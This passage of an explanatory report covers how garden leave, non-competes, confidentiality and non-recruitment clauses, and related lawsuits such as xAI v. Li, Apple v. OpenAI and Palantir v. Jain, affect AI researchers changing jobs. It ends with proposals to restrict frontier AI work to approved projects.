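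Four sources are decent evidence that the terms exist, but not of how many people have them. The reporting also did not distinguish garden leave from non-competes. A researcher who spends a year at home might be serving 12 months' notice, or six months' notice followed by a six-month non-compete. The difference matters in court because an English judge can shorten garden leave more easily than a non-compete.

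Some staff reportedly considered moving to California, where non-competes are void and garden leave is weak because most employees can quit immediately. Judging by the DraftKings case, they would be safer transferring to a Google office in California well before resigning than resigning in London and then moving.

### What an employer in England may protect

The leading English case on employees' non-competes, *Herbert Morris v. Saxelby* (1916), concerned Saxelby, an engineer who had worked for the lifting-machinery maker Herbert Morris since leaving school. He had promised not to help make or sell several kinds of lifting equipment anywhere in the United Kingdom for seven years after leaving the company. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, refused to enforce the promise. An employer may use a non-compete to protect its trade secrets and customer relationships, but not to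 prevent competition from someone it has trained well.

Lord Shaw explained the difference by separating a worker's "objective" knowledge, such as trade secrets and customers' names, which belongs to the employer, from "subjective" knowledge, such as aptitude and skill, which belongs to the worker even if the employer paid for the training. Google therefore cannot restrain a researcher merely because DeepMind made them good at their job. But if the researcher also knows trade secrets, a non-compete that protects those secrets also keeps the researcher's skill from rivals.

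The employer has to prove that the clause was reasonable when the employee signed it. A researcher who signed as a new graduate and now helps run the Gemini project could argue that 12 months was excessive for the original job. The employer would answer that it expected the graduate to move into senior roles. Employers can avoid this dispute by issuing a new contract with each promotion.

English judges have limited power to repair a clause that goes too far. Mary-Caroline Tillman, a senior recruiter at the executive search firm Egon Zehnder, wanted to join a competitor before her six-month non-compete ran out. The clause barred her from being "interested" in a competing business, which would have prevented her from owning even a few shares in one. In *Tillman v. Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court agreed that this was too broad, but it struck out "interested" and upheld the rest of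 the clause.

A judge may delete words from a clause only if the rest still makes sense without adding or changing any words, and only if the deletion does not greatly change the overall effect of the restrictions. This helps an employer whose contract contains a stray phrase, but not one whose non-compete is too long, because the judge cannot change "12 months" to "six months". A New York judge could enforce six months of a year-long ban, whereas an English judge who finds a year too long cannot enforce any of it.

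### When a judge will enforce garden leave

An employer that wants to impose garden leave usually needs a contract that allows it. In *William Hill v. Tucker* (1998), Tucker, a senior dealer at the bookmaker, had to give six months' notice but gave only one month's and planned to join a competitor. The company told him to stay at home on full pay for the six months and asked for an injunction. The Court of Appeal refused. Tucker held a specialised post and his skills needed regular practice, so he was entitled to do the work as well as receive the salary, and nothing in his contract let the company take the work away.

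An AI researcher could make the same argument, probably with more force, since few skills go out of date faster. For this reason, Platinum Media Group (2023) told British employers to make sure their contracts let them impose garden leave, and noted that other restrictions can begin once the leave ends.

A garden leave clause does not guarantee an injunction. The Court of Appeal said in Tucker's case that an employer must justify one on much the same grounds as a non-compete. But the judge can choose how long the order lasts. In *GFI Group v. Eaglestone*, a case from the 1990s, a broker had agreed to give 20 weeks' notice, and the judge held him to 13. An employer that asks for too much garden leave may therefore still get some, which makes a long notice period less risky for the employer than a long non-compete, though more expensive because the employer has to keep paying the employee.

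### The researcher in London

Suppose the pre-training researcher from the opening example works in London. A judge would very likely enforce three months of garden leave on full pay, because the contract allows it and the period is modest for someone who knows the plans for the next model. The dispute would be over the 12-month non-compete that follows.

The usual upper limit for a non-compete in England is 12 months, according to Proskauer's *Post-Brexit UK employment reform*, though the limit depends partly on the employee's role. In *Restrictive covenants and reform government consultation on non-compete clauses*, the law firm Ward Hadaway advises employers to keep non-competes to about six months unless they have an exceptional justification. An AI researcher's knowledge of which data a frontier model will use and which expensive experiments failed might well be such a justification.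 In *Dyson Technology v. Pellerey* (2016), the Court of Appeal upheld a 12-month non-compete against an engineer who knew about a secret Dyson project and wanted to join Tesla.

The garden leave does not automatically count towards the 12-month non-compete. In *Credit Suisse v. Armstrong* (1996), the Court of Appeal held that an employer could enforce garden leave and then a non-compete, though it accepted that a judge might refuse to enforce the non-compete after an exceptionally long garden leave. Many English contracts subtract time spent on garden leave from the non-compete, but this researcher's does not.

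If a court decides the case, the researcher will therefore start at the rival either three or 15 months after resigning. If the clause covers only companies that compete directly in language models, the employer is somewhat more likely to win than to lose. A clause covering any work in AI would probably fail. Neither side can count on the judge to choose a date in between, and the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs, so the two sides are more likely to settle on such a date than to go to judgment. The rival might agree, for example, that the researcher will start after nine months and won't work on pre-training for a few months after that.

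English courts will also enforce a reasonable promise not to recruit colleagues. As in San Francisco and New York, the researcher loses the unvested shares. But the same contract could keep the researcher out of work longer in London than in either of those cities.

### Plans to change British law

In May 2023 the Conservative government announced that it would limit non-competes to three months. The cap would have shortened the London researcher's longest wait from 15 months to six. XpertHR's *Length of non-compete clauses limited to three months* notes that the plan did not apply to garden leave or paid notice periods, so an employer could have made up the difference by asking for longer notice. The government never introduced the cap.

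The Labour government reopened the question in November 2025 with the working paper from the Department for Business and Trade. The paper asked for views on a time limit, a complete ban, a ban below a certain salary, and a combination of a time limit and a salary threshold. A three-month limit would affect most existing clauses, since polling found that 71% last longer. A ban below a salary threshold would not help AI researchers who earn more than the threshold.

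The department also suggested different limits for large and small companies, such as three months for employers with more than 250 staff and six for the rest. Google would then have to release researchers sooner than a start-up would. This might help start-ups hire from DeepMind, but people who joined a start-up would find it harder to leave for another one.

The department pointed out that a very short limit could lead workers to obey every non-compete clause, reasonable or not, because hardly anyone would go to court over a ban of one to three months. The department would have to make clear that short clauses still needed to pass the ordinary test.

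If the government banned non-competes altogether, employers could turn to garden leave. The department counted this as a possible benefit, because workers on garden leave get paid. In *Shorter smarter or scrapped noncompetes at a crossroads*, the law firm Macfarlanes described garden leave as "in effect" a paid non-compete and complained that the department had not considered it in detail. In February 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, called non-competes a "blunt" tool and suggested that garden leave and confidentiality agreements may do less harm, according to Withers' *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses*.

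Garden leave is easier on the worker than a non-compete because the researcher stays on full pay. Some engineers with non-competes have had to choose between living on savings and taking a job outside their field. But for a start-up that needs the researcher now, six months of garden leave is as bad as a six-month non-compete.

British start-ups made this complaint in an open letter on 29 September 2026. Its 22 signatories included the chief executives of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia, according to *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026). They wanted ministers to curb long notice periods and garden leave as well as non-competes, because companies might otherwise replace one restriction with another. They called employers' failure to drop the restrictions voluntarily a "classic collective action problem". A company that released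 its staff at once would lose them quickly while still waiting months for recruits from its competitors.

Ten days later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate so that non-competes would "no longer be a barrier to hiring" for promising start-ups and growing companies. Ingham (2026) reported in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* that Burnham gave no timetable and did not say what the law would cover. Burnham also promised "options to address the wider use of restrictive practices", which could include garden leave. Financial companies objected. TheCityUK, which represents many of them, supported some reform but warned against a single rule for every industry.

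Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, understood the plan to cover lengthy notice periods but expected employers to use garden leave more. On the day of the speech, Crane (2026), writing for the barristers' chambers 11KBW in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, could say little more than that the government intended to do something. The Budget later in October did not settle the matter, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. In early December 2026 the old rules still applied, so a researcher resigning from DeepMind could not rely on Burnham's promise.

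### Germany, Ontario and China

Germany's Commercial Code limits non-competes to two years and requires the employer to pay at least half of the employee's previous pay while the ban lasts. A clause that promises no compensation is void. If a clause promises less than that minimum, the employee can choose whether to comply and take the money or ignore the clause. A two-year ban therefore costs the employer at least one year's pay, which discourages employers from imposing bans on people who know nothing important.

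The German rule can leave AI researchers with much less than half their total earnings. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 2022 that shares awarded by an employer's parent company do not normally count as pay when calculating the compensation owed during a non-compete. A researcher in Munich who earned €200,000 a year from a German subsidiary and €1 million a year in its American parent's shares might receive only €100,000 a year for staying out of the field.

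Ontario, the Canadian province that includes Toronto, has banned most employee non-competes since October 2021. The ban exempts executives, meaning chief executives, presidents and a list of other chief officers, and people who sell a business and then work for the buyer. An ordinary researcher in Toronto is almost as free to join a competitor as one in San Francisco. A chief scientist might not be, because the list of executives ends with "any other chief executive position", and an employer could argue that this includes the person in charge of research.

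China allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who have a duty of confidentiality, so most researchers at a leading AI company would qualify. The employer must pay monthly compensation during the ban. If the contract doesn't set an amount, a worker who has complied can claim 30% of their average pay over the previous year, or the local minimum wage if that is higher. An employee can ask a court to end the restriction if the employer is at fault for not paying the compensation for three months.

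A British rule requiring compensation for non-competes would protect hairdressers and shop workers whose employers impose them out of habit. It would probably change little at DeepMind, which reportedly already pays people while they wait to join a rival, because half or even all of a researcher's salary is little to pay to keep a rival from learning how the next model works.

### Whether garden leave keeps people

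Google DeepMind has been hiring fewer people for each one who leaves. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, counted arrivals and departures among 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

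The figure is a ratio, so it can fall for different reasons. A company that hires 120 people while ten leave has a ratio of 12. The ratio drops to two if either departures rise to 60 or hiring falls to 20. DeepMind's technical staff has grown by about 27% a year since 2022, so departures probably rose. But Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023, at the start of the quarter with the high ratio. If Zeki counted the transfers as arrivals, the starting figure was inflated.

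Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% joined a direct competitor, whatever waiting periods they had to serve. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found a London start-up that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, and investors with that much money can wait for a founder to complete a waiting period.

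The comparison with other companies also gives little reason to think that restrictions decide who stays. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left and OpenAI hired 5.7, though both are based in California, where they cannot enforce non-competes. Meta, also based in California, hired only three. Anthropic and OpenAI were growing very fast from a small base, which raises the ratio even if their staff are no more loyal.

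None of this shows what would have happened at DeepMind without garden leave, when the ratio might have fallen to one. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Those pressures grew while the restrictions were in place, so a rise in departures does not mean the restrictions had no effect. The ratio also covers DeepMind's staff worldwide, including Californians whom the British terms do not bind.

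A better test would compare DeepMind researchers in London with colleagues in California doing similar work. It would also record how long each person waited before starting their next job, since garden leave could delay every move without preventing any.

Restrictions on leaving may also discourage people from joining. In Zeki's data on research and engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later. Competitors' expansion could easily explain most of that drop. But recruiters in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues turned down more jobs when they noticed a non-compete, and after de Freitas's posts a researcher considering DeepMind was more likely to look for one.

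### The ban on criticising Google

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that DeepMind staff were protesting against another term in their contracts. The term is a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company that continues after people leave, though some accounts called it a confidentiality agreement. Staff have asked their managers to remove it, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and one employee told the Post that the public deserves to know about AI's possible harms, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

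The clause does not stop anyone from changing jobs. A researcher could serve out the garden leave, join Anthropic and still be unable, on paper, to say publicly that Google had released a model too soon. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would let the researcher say so, as long as the statement revealed no secrets.

British law already limits such clauses. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, no contract can prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which includes telling the employer or the appropriate regulator about a likely danger to health or safety. In this respect the Act is broader than the American trade-secret statute, which protects only reports of suspected violations of law. The Act sets much stricter conditions for going to a journalist than for reporting to an employer or regulator, and a general warning that AI companies are moving too fast might not meet them.

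Google told the Washington Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It has begun removing the clause from new contracts but has not changed old ones. One employee said that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Void non-competes also intimidate some workers into staying in their jobs. Google could remove most of the doubt by writing to everyone who signed the clause, as California required employers to do for non-competes in 2024.

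## AI companies in court over departing staff, 2025 to 2026

Since August 2025, xAI, Apple and Palantir have sued over staff who left for other AI companies. xAI and Apple are based in California and could not enforce non-competes, so they relied on trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements. Both also sued OpenAI, which had recruited their employees. Palantir sued in New York and relied partly on non-competes. Federal prosecutors also won a conviction against a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets.

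### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train its model, Grok, and had access to every part of the company's technology. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares in the summer of 2025 and received the last of the money on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage, after renaming and compressing them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI, starting on 19 August.

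xAI said it had arranged the last $2.2 million of share sales because it valued Li and wanted to keep him. This may have had the opposite effect, because staff at a private company often need its help to sell their shares, and Li no longer had that reason to stay.

xAI sued Li on 28 August for breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud. It said he had admitted taking the files, first in a handwritten document and then in meetings, with his lawyer present each time. Former employers seldom have evidence that good. If xAI's account is right, it had no need to argue that Li would inevitably use its secrets, because he had taken copies of them.

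On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency injunction that lasts until a judge can hold a fuller hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), a draft that she modified and signed, gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. He also had to list everywhere he had stored it and answer xAI's questions under oath.

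The order also barred Li from having "any role or responsibility" related to generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. Until then, he also could not discuss generative AI with those companies' employees, suppliers or customers. Read literally, that included ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and so almost everyone Li knew.

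OpenAI could still have employed Li in another role, but it would have had little other work for a researcher who trained language models. For him, the order was therefore close to a short non-compete. The order was due to expire on 7 October, after five weeks, unless the judge or the parties extended it.

The order may surprise Californians. The federal trade-secret act does not let a judge stop someone from taking a job, only set conditions on the job if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation. Lin gave her reasons aloud at the hearing but not in the order. The best justification is that the ban applied only until Li had deleted the files. He could then work on generative AI at OpenAI with everything he remembered, as long as he did not disclose or use xAI's secrets. But xAI decided when the deletion was complete, and it had an obvious incentive to delay.

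Li's contract defined confidential information to include know-how and any other "non-public information" that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Almost everything useful that Li had learned while training Grok would fit that definition. Lin's order adopted it, though she was dealing mainly with copied files. If xAI tried to apply the definition to what Li remembered for the rest of his career, he could argue that it was a disguised non-compete, like the agreement in *Brown v. TGS Management*.

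The order is a weak precedent because Li hardly contested it. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that Lin would issue one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The lawyer was more worried that some of its terms would force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. Lin let Li object to those terms but thought the limits on Li's work raised no such problem.

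Li never joined OpenAI. His start date had passed two weeks before the order, so the order cannot be the only reason.

### Why xAI could not sue OpenAI for hiring them

In September 2025, xAI filed a separate suit accusing OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal secrets. Besides Li, xAI accused a second engineer of copying source code to a personal laptop and then deleting it while he still worked at xAI. It also complained about a finance executive who had seen confidential information during three months at the company, but did not allege that he had taken any.

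xAI also found it suspicious that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li a link to a storage site the day before he allegedly copied the files. OpenAI (2025) replied that the link led to documents about pay and benefits, in a folder to which Li could not upload anything. It said that new employees had to promise not to bring confidential information from earlier jobs, and it accused xAI of suing to frighten people out of leaving. It also noted that several of xAI's own founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

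OpenAI also made the good point that xAI claimed its source code was in danger but had not asked for an emergency order against OpenAI, as it had against Li. OpenAI said its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI before the suit which information was missing, so that they could look for it, but had received no answer.

Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* reports her view that xAI had sued the wrong party, even if the employees' thefts were serious. xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal secrets, or that the employees used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI.

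Waymo, by contrast, had evidence about what Uber itself knew when it hired Anthony Levandowski. Without similar evidence, a new employer is not responsible for what a recruit did while leaving their old job.

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to amend its complaint, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she refused on the grounds that it should have investigated before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

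This rule is hard on a company whose secrets were really stolen. The best evidence of misuse would be in OpenAI's code and internal messages, which xAI could generally demand to see only if the court did not dismiss its complaint. But without the rule, any AI company that lost a few researchers to a rival could search that rival's records.

xAI built its amended complaint around a presentation Li had given during OpenAI's hiring process. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI said OpenAI wanted to learn how xAI had built Grok 4, released in July 2025, because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training that Li understood.

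Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time with prejudice, meaning xAI cannot bring the same claims again. She held that asking candidates about past projects and working out where they would fit are routine parts of hiring and do not amount to encouraging theft. If they did, an employer could be liable whenever it asked a candidate about earlier work, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. xAI also had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed something confidential, according to The Next Web (2026).

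Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator quoted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, summarised the ruling as "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one". She added that xAI had to show that OpenAI had received and used the secrets, which is slightly too strict because the federal act also covers knowingly acquiring a stolen secret without using it. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI did this either.

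The decision protects a company that asks ordinary interview questions, but not a candidate who reveals too much in answering them. The pre-training researcher from the opening example can probably tell an interviewer at a rival that they led a large training run and learned how to spot problems early. If they name the data mixture their employer plans to use next, they have probably broken their confidentiality agreement, and an interviewer who presses for more gives their employer the kind of evidence that xAI lacked.

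Lin's rulings in favour of OpenAI did not decide whether Li stole anything, and they did not dispose of xAI's separate claims against him.

### Apple and OpenAI's hardware team

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after xAI's final defeat, in a dispute about consumer devices rather than AI models. It also sued two of its former employees and io, a hardware company that OpenAI had bought in 2025 for about $6.5 billion. Tang Yew Tan, a former Apple vice president who had overseen product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, helped found io in 2024 and became OpenAI's chief hardware officer after the purchase. Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, had left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026.

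Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) accuses Liu of keeping a work laptop and using a previously unknown bug to get into Apple's shared folders. He allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including details of unreleased products, over several weeks while he was developing hardware for OpenAI. Apple says he also advised a former colleague on which secret material to study before her OpenAI interview and how to copy files without alerting Apple's security team. Much of this comes from messages Apple says it found on the colleague's work laptop, including one in which Liu allegedly reacted to his continued access with "LOL".

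The accusations against Tan concern how OpenAI recruits. Apple says he used the secret code name of an unannounced product to ask a candidate about Apple's plans for it. He allegedly told candidates still working at Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". One replied that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office". Apple also says that Tan and his colleagues gave new recruits an internal document on how Apple handles departing staff, and that Tan told recruits not to reveal where they were going.

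If Apple can prove this, its case will be much stronger than xAI's. Lin held that asking candidates about their work is routine, but asking them to bring an employer's unreleased parts is not. Tan is a senior executive at OpenAI, so Apple is accusing OpenAI itself of misconduct, which xAI had failed to do. Liu allegedly took the files while he worked for OpenAI, whereas Li never started there. No court has yet tried Apple's allegations.

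Apple's claims about its other former employees vary in strength. It alleges that some emailed confidential information to their personal accounts before leaving for OpenAI, and it can probably prove this from its own email records. It alleges that others are improperly using their knowledge of Apple's secrets to help OpenAI build hardware. That claim is closer to inevitable disclosure, and Apple would need evidence that particular designs use particular secrets. It offers one example, alleging that a supplier used a secret metal-finishing technique for OpenAI after being misled into thinking Apple had agreed.

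An AI laboratory would find that kind of evidence harder to get. Someone can inspect the metal finish on a rival's device or ask the supplier which company ordered it. If a rival copied a laboratory's better mixture of training data, the rival's next model would be somewhat better, but the laboratory could not tell from the model alone whether the improvement came from copying or from the rival's own experiments.

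Hiring Apple's staff was lawful in itself. OpenAI has hired 400 former Apple employees, according to PPC Land. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that recruiting hundreds of people from Apple is not illegal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if the recruits had brought confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

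Apple has asked for damages, legal fees and broad injunctions, both during the case and permanently, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A judge could forbid OpenAI to use Apple's designs and still let everyone keep their jobs. If OpenAI then had to redesign a nearly finished product, that could hurt it far more than losing two employees.

Apple says it wrote to OpenAI about its concerns in February 2026 and never heard back. OpenAI had made much the same complaint about xAI a few months earlier. A company would be wise to answer such a letter, because ignoring it makes it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know what its recruits had taken.

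### Palantir's non-competes in New York

Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software, sued two former engineers, Radha Jain and Joanna Cohen, in New York in October 2025. Both had left for Percepta, a start-up that helps businesses adopt AI and is backed by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. In December, Palantir added Percepta's chief executive, Hirsh Jain, also a former Palantir employee, to the suit. Palantir accused the three of using its secrets to build a "copycat" company, according to Carrier Management (2026).

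Radha Jain and Cohen had signed 12-month non-competes, but Hirsh Jain had not. The non-competes barred the two engineers from working for a company in "the same or similar business" if they would be doing any of the work they had done at Palantir.

In February 2026, Judge Oetken, in *Opinion and Order*, found that these non-competes were probably unenforceable. He accepted that Palantir had an interest in protecting its confidential information and customer relationships. He also thought one year was reasonable and that the clause needed no geographic limit, because Palantir sells worldwide. But he objected to the word "similar". Palantir had 711 customers across so many industries that its own representative could not name an industry where it had no customers, so almost any AI or data company was similar to it in some way.

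The limit on job functions did not narrow the non-compete enough. It covered any work an employee had ever done at Palantir, even if that work was only a small part of the new job. Someone who had written code in their first year and then spent several years in marketing could not take a programming job at a similar company. When Oetken asked which jobs at Percepta the two engineers could lawfully do, Palantir could suggest only janitor and chief operating officer.

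A New York judge can enforce part of an excessive non-compete, but Palantir had not asked for that. Oetken was reluctant to do it anyway, partly because Palantir had required every new recruit in the departing employees' position to sign the clause to get the job. His reasoning weakens the position of an AI company that gives everyone the same broad contract and expects a judge to narrow it later. In the example of the New York researcher, it makes the employer more likely to lose entirely if the clause covers all AI work.

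An AI company could avoid most of these objections by drafting more carefully. Oetken cited an earlier case, *IBM v. Papermaster*, in which a judge upheld a non-compete that applied only to competitors of the divisions where the employee had worked in his last two years. A laboratory could similarly bar a pre-training researcher from pre-training work at companies that develop frontier models. The researcher could still take many jobs in AI, and the laboratory could explain which secrets the clause protected.

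Palantir had more success with its ban on recruiting colleagues. Hirsh Jain had arranged to meet both engineers and then introduced them to people at Percepta. In messages about which Palantir staff to hire next, the two Jains discussed who was "poachable", and one of them was keen to "pillage the best devs". They argued that the people who joined Percepta had decided to leave on their own. Oetken rejected this argument because their contracts also forbade recruiting or trying to recruit colleagues, regardless of who initiated contact.

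The judge barred Hirsh Jain from recruiting Palantir staff for 12 months and Radha Jain for 24 months, both counted from 3 November 2025. A California court would probably have treated a no-recruitment clause as void, although that is less certain for a senior executive like Hirsh Jain.

Oetken would not enforce a separate clause that kept Cohen away from Palantir's customers, because it covered companies she had never served and some that had only asked about Palantir's products. He did order her not to use or disclose Palantir's confidential information. On the day she resigned, she had sent herself company documents, saved them on her phone and deleted them from her laptop. Over three days around her resignation, she had opened 62 confidential sales and marketing documents, more than in the previous four months combined. She had also photographed some of Palantir's material and could not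 explain why she needed it.

There was no evidence that Percepta or General Catalyst had any Palantir material, and Oetken thought Palantir would struggle to prove inevitable disclosure. He instead relied on Cohen's conduct, reasoning that someone who has disregarded her obligations once may do so again. The Seventh Circuit had also given weight to William Redmond's dishonesty in the PepsiCo case, but Redmond was barred from starting his new job, while Cohen was allowed to return to hers.

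Palantir also asked Judge Oetken to bar Hirsh Jain from working at Percepta, though Jain's contract contained no non-compete. Oetken refused. He found that Jain had probably broken his promise not to recruit, but that staff had not left Palantir en masse and no theft was serious enough to taint the whole start-up. He also declined to impose a non-compete on Jain because New York law disfavors them.

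This was a preliminary ruling, so a later trial could change the result. On 3 November 2025, the two engineers had agreed not to work for Percepta until Oetken ruled. Percepta had announced its launch only a month earlier, and it was without them for about three and a half months.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of trade-secret theft and economic espionage for China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of each, but only the theft convictions survived. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI technology, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

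In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, a ruling partly reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, but upheld the theft convictions. The theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

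On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Levandowski received 18 months for stealing a single document, so the number of pages taken does not reliably predict the sentence.

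Ding is appealing. Although he was acquitted on espionage charges, the State Department has meanwhile sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Who was kept out of work

The judges in the civil cases granted much less than a full non-compete. The table leaves out Apple's suit, which has not been tried.

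| Case | What the plaintiff wanted | What the judge ordered | Time out of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | Enforcement of a confidentiality agreement | Return of files, and no generative AI work for competitors until he had deleted them | Up to five weeks under the first order |
| xAI v. OpenAI | A finding that OpenAI had misappropriated its secrets | Nothing; case dismissed | None |
| Palantir v. Jain | Enforcement of non-competes and other promises, and a ban on Hirsh Jain working at Percepta | Limits on recruiting and on the use of confidential information | About three and a half months for two engineers, by agreement |

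The longest absence in the table came from non-competes that the judge later found probably unenforceable. Radha Jain and Cohen may have agreed to stay away because they feared a worse result at an emergency hearing, especially with Cohen's copied documents in evidence. Palantir gained a delay longer than the three months' garden leave in the New York example, and the ruling did not require it to pay them for that time.

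An AI company could sue just to delay a departing researcher's move to a competitor. In California, a suit based on a non-compete would be risky because the researcher could countersue and recover legal fees. A trade-secret claim doesn't automatically carry that risk, but a judge would want evidence before limiting anyone's work. Li and Cohen both allegedly provided such evidence by copying files just before they left. A researcher who takes nothing, returns the laptop and recruits nobody leaves a former employer with very little to show a judge in San Francisco. In New York, a carefully written non-compete could still keep the same researcher from joining a competitor for several months.

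## Could a law confine AI experts to approved projects?

Congress could probably limit frontier AI work in the United States to approved projects without restricting individual researchers, because anyone who quit an approved project would have nowhere else to do the same job. A law restricting the researchers themselves would face stronger constitutional objections, though careful drafting could answer most of them. The published proposals focus on chips, companies and research, and discuss employment only briefly.

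### What the proposals would mean for researchers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, mainly through a limit on computing power. The draft drew partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting research as well. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the race to build AI much smarter than people. They argue that limiting computing power would not work for long by itself, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two thirds each year. Under Article VIII of their draft, an international body would decide which AI research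 to prohibit. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or let anyone within their borders do it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Article IX covers the researchers. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with people working near the prohibited areas and penalised anyone who did prohibited research. Inspectors could interview people who had done such research in the past and monitor their employment status. Another version of *Article IX*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about superintelligence, would also have inspectors monitor their "whereabouts". A government can learn where someone works from tax records, but tracking their movements is far more intrusive. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a phone company's records of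 where a customer has been.

Neither article would require a researcher to stay in a job or join a particular project. Both leave the necessary statutes to each country and do not address how these would fit with existing employment law. Scher and colleagues expect the agreement to put some experts out of work. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects so that they would be less tempted to build weapons for someone else. The articles do not specify who would pay AI researchers, how much or for how long.

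*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the American government brought the most advanced AI development into a single project. The government might use the Defense Production Act to take over so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the act's reach is contested.

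Staff of this single project could report safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve each complaint. Such a channel matters more when there is only one project. A researcher who thinks OpenAI is being reckless can move to Anthropic today, but staff of a single project could only complain or leave the field.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill that comes closest to a licensing system. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

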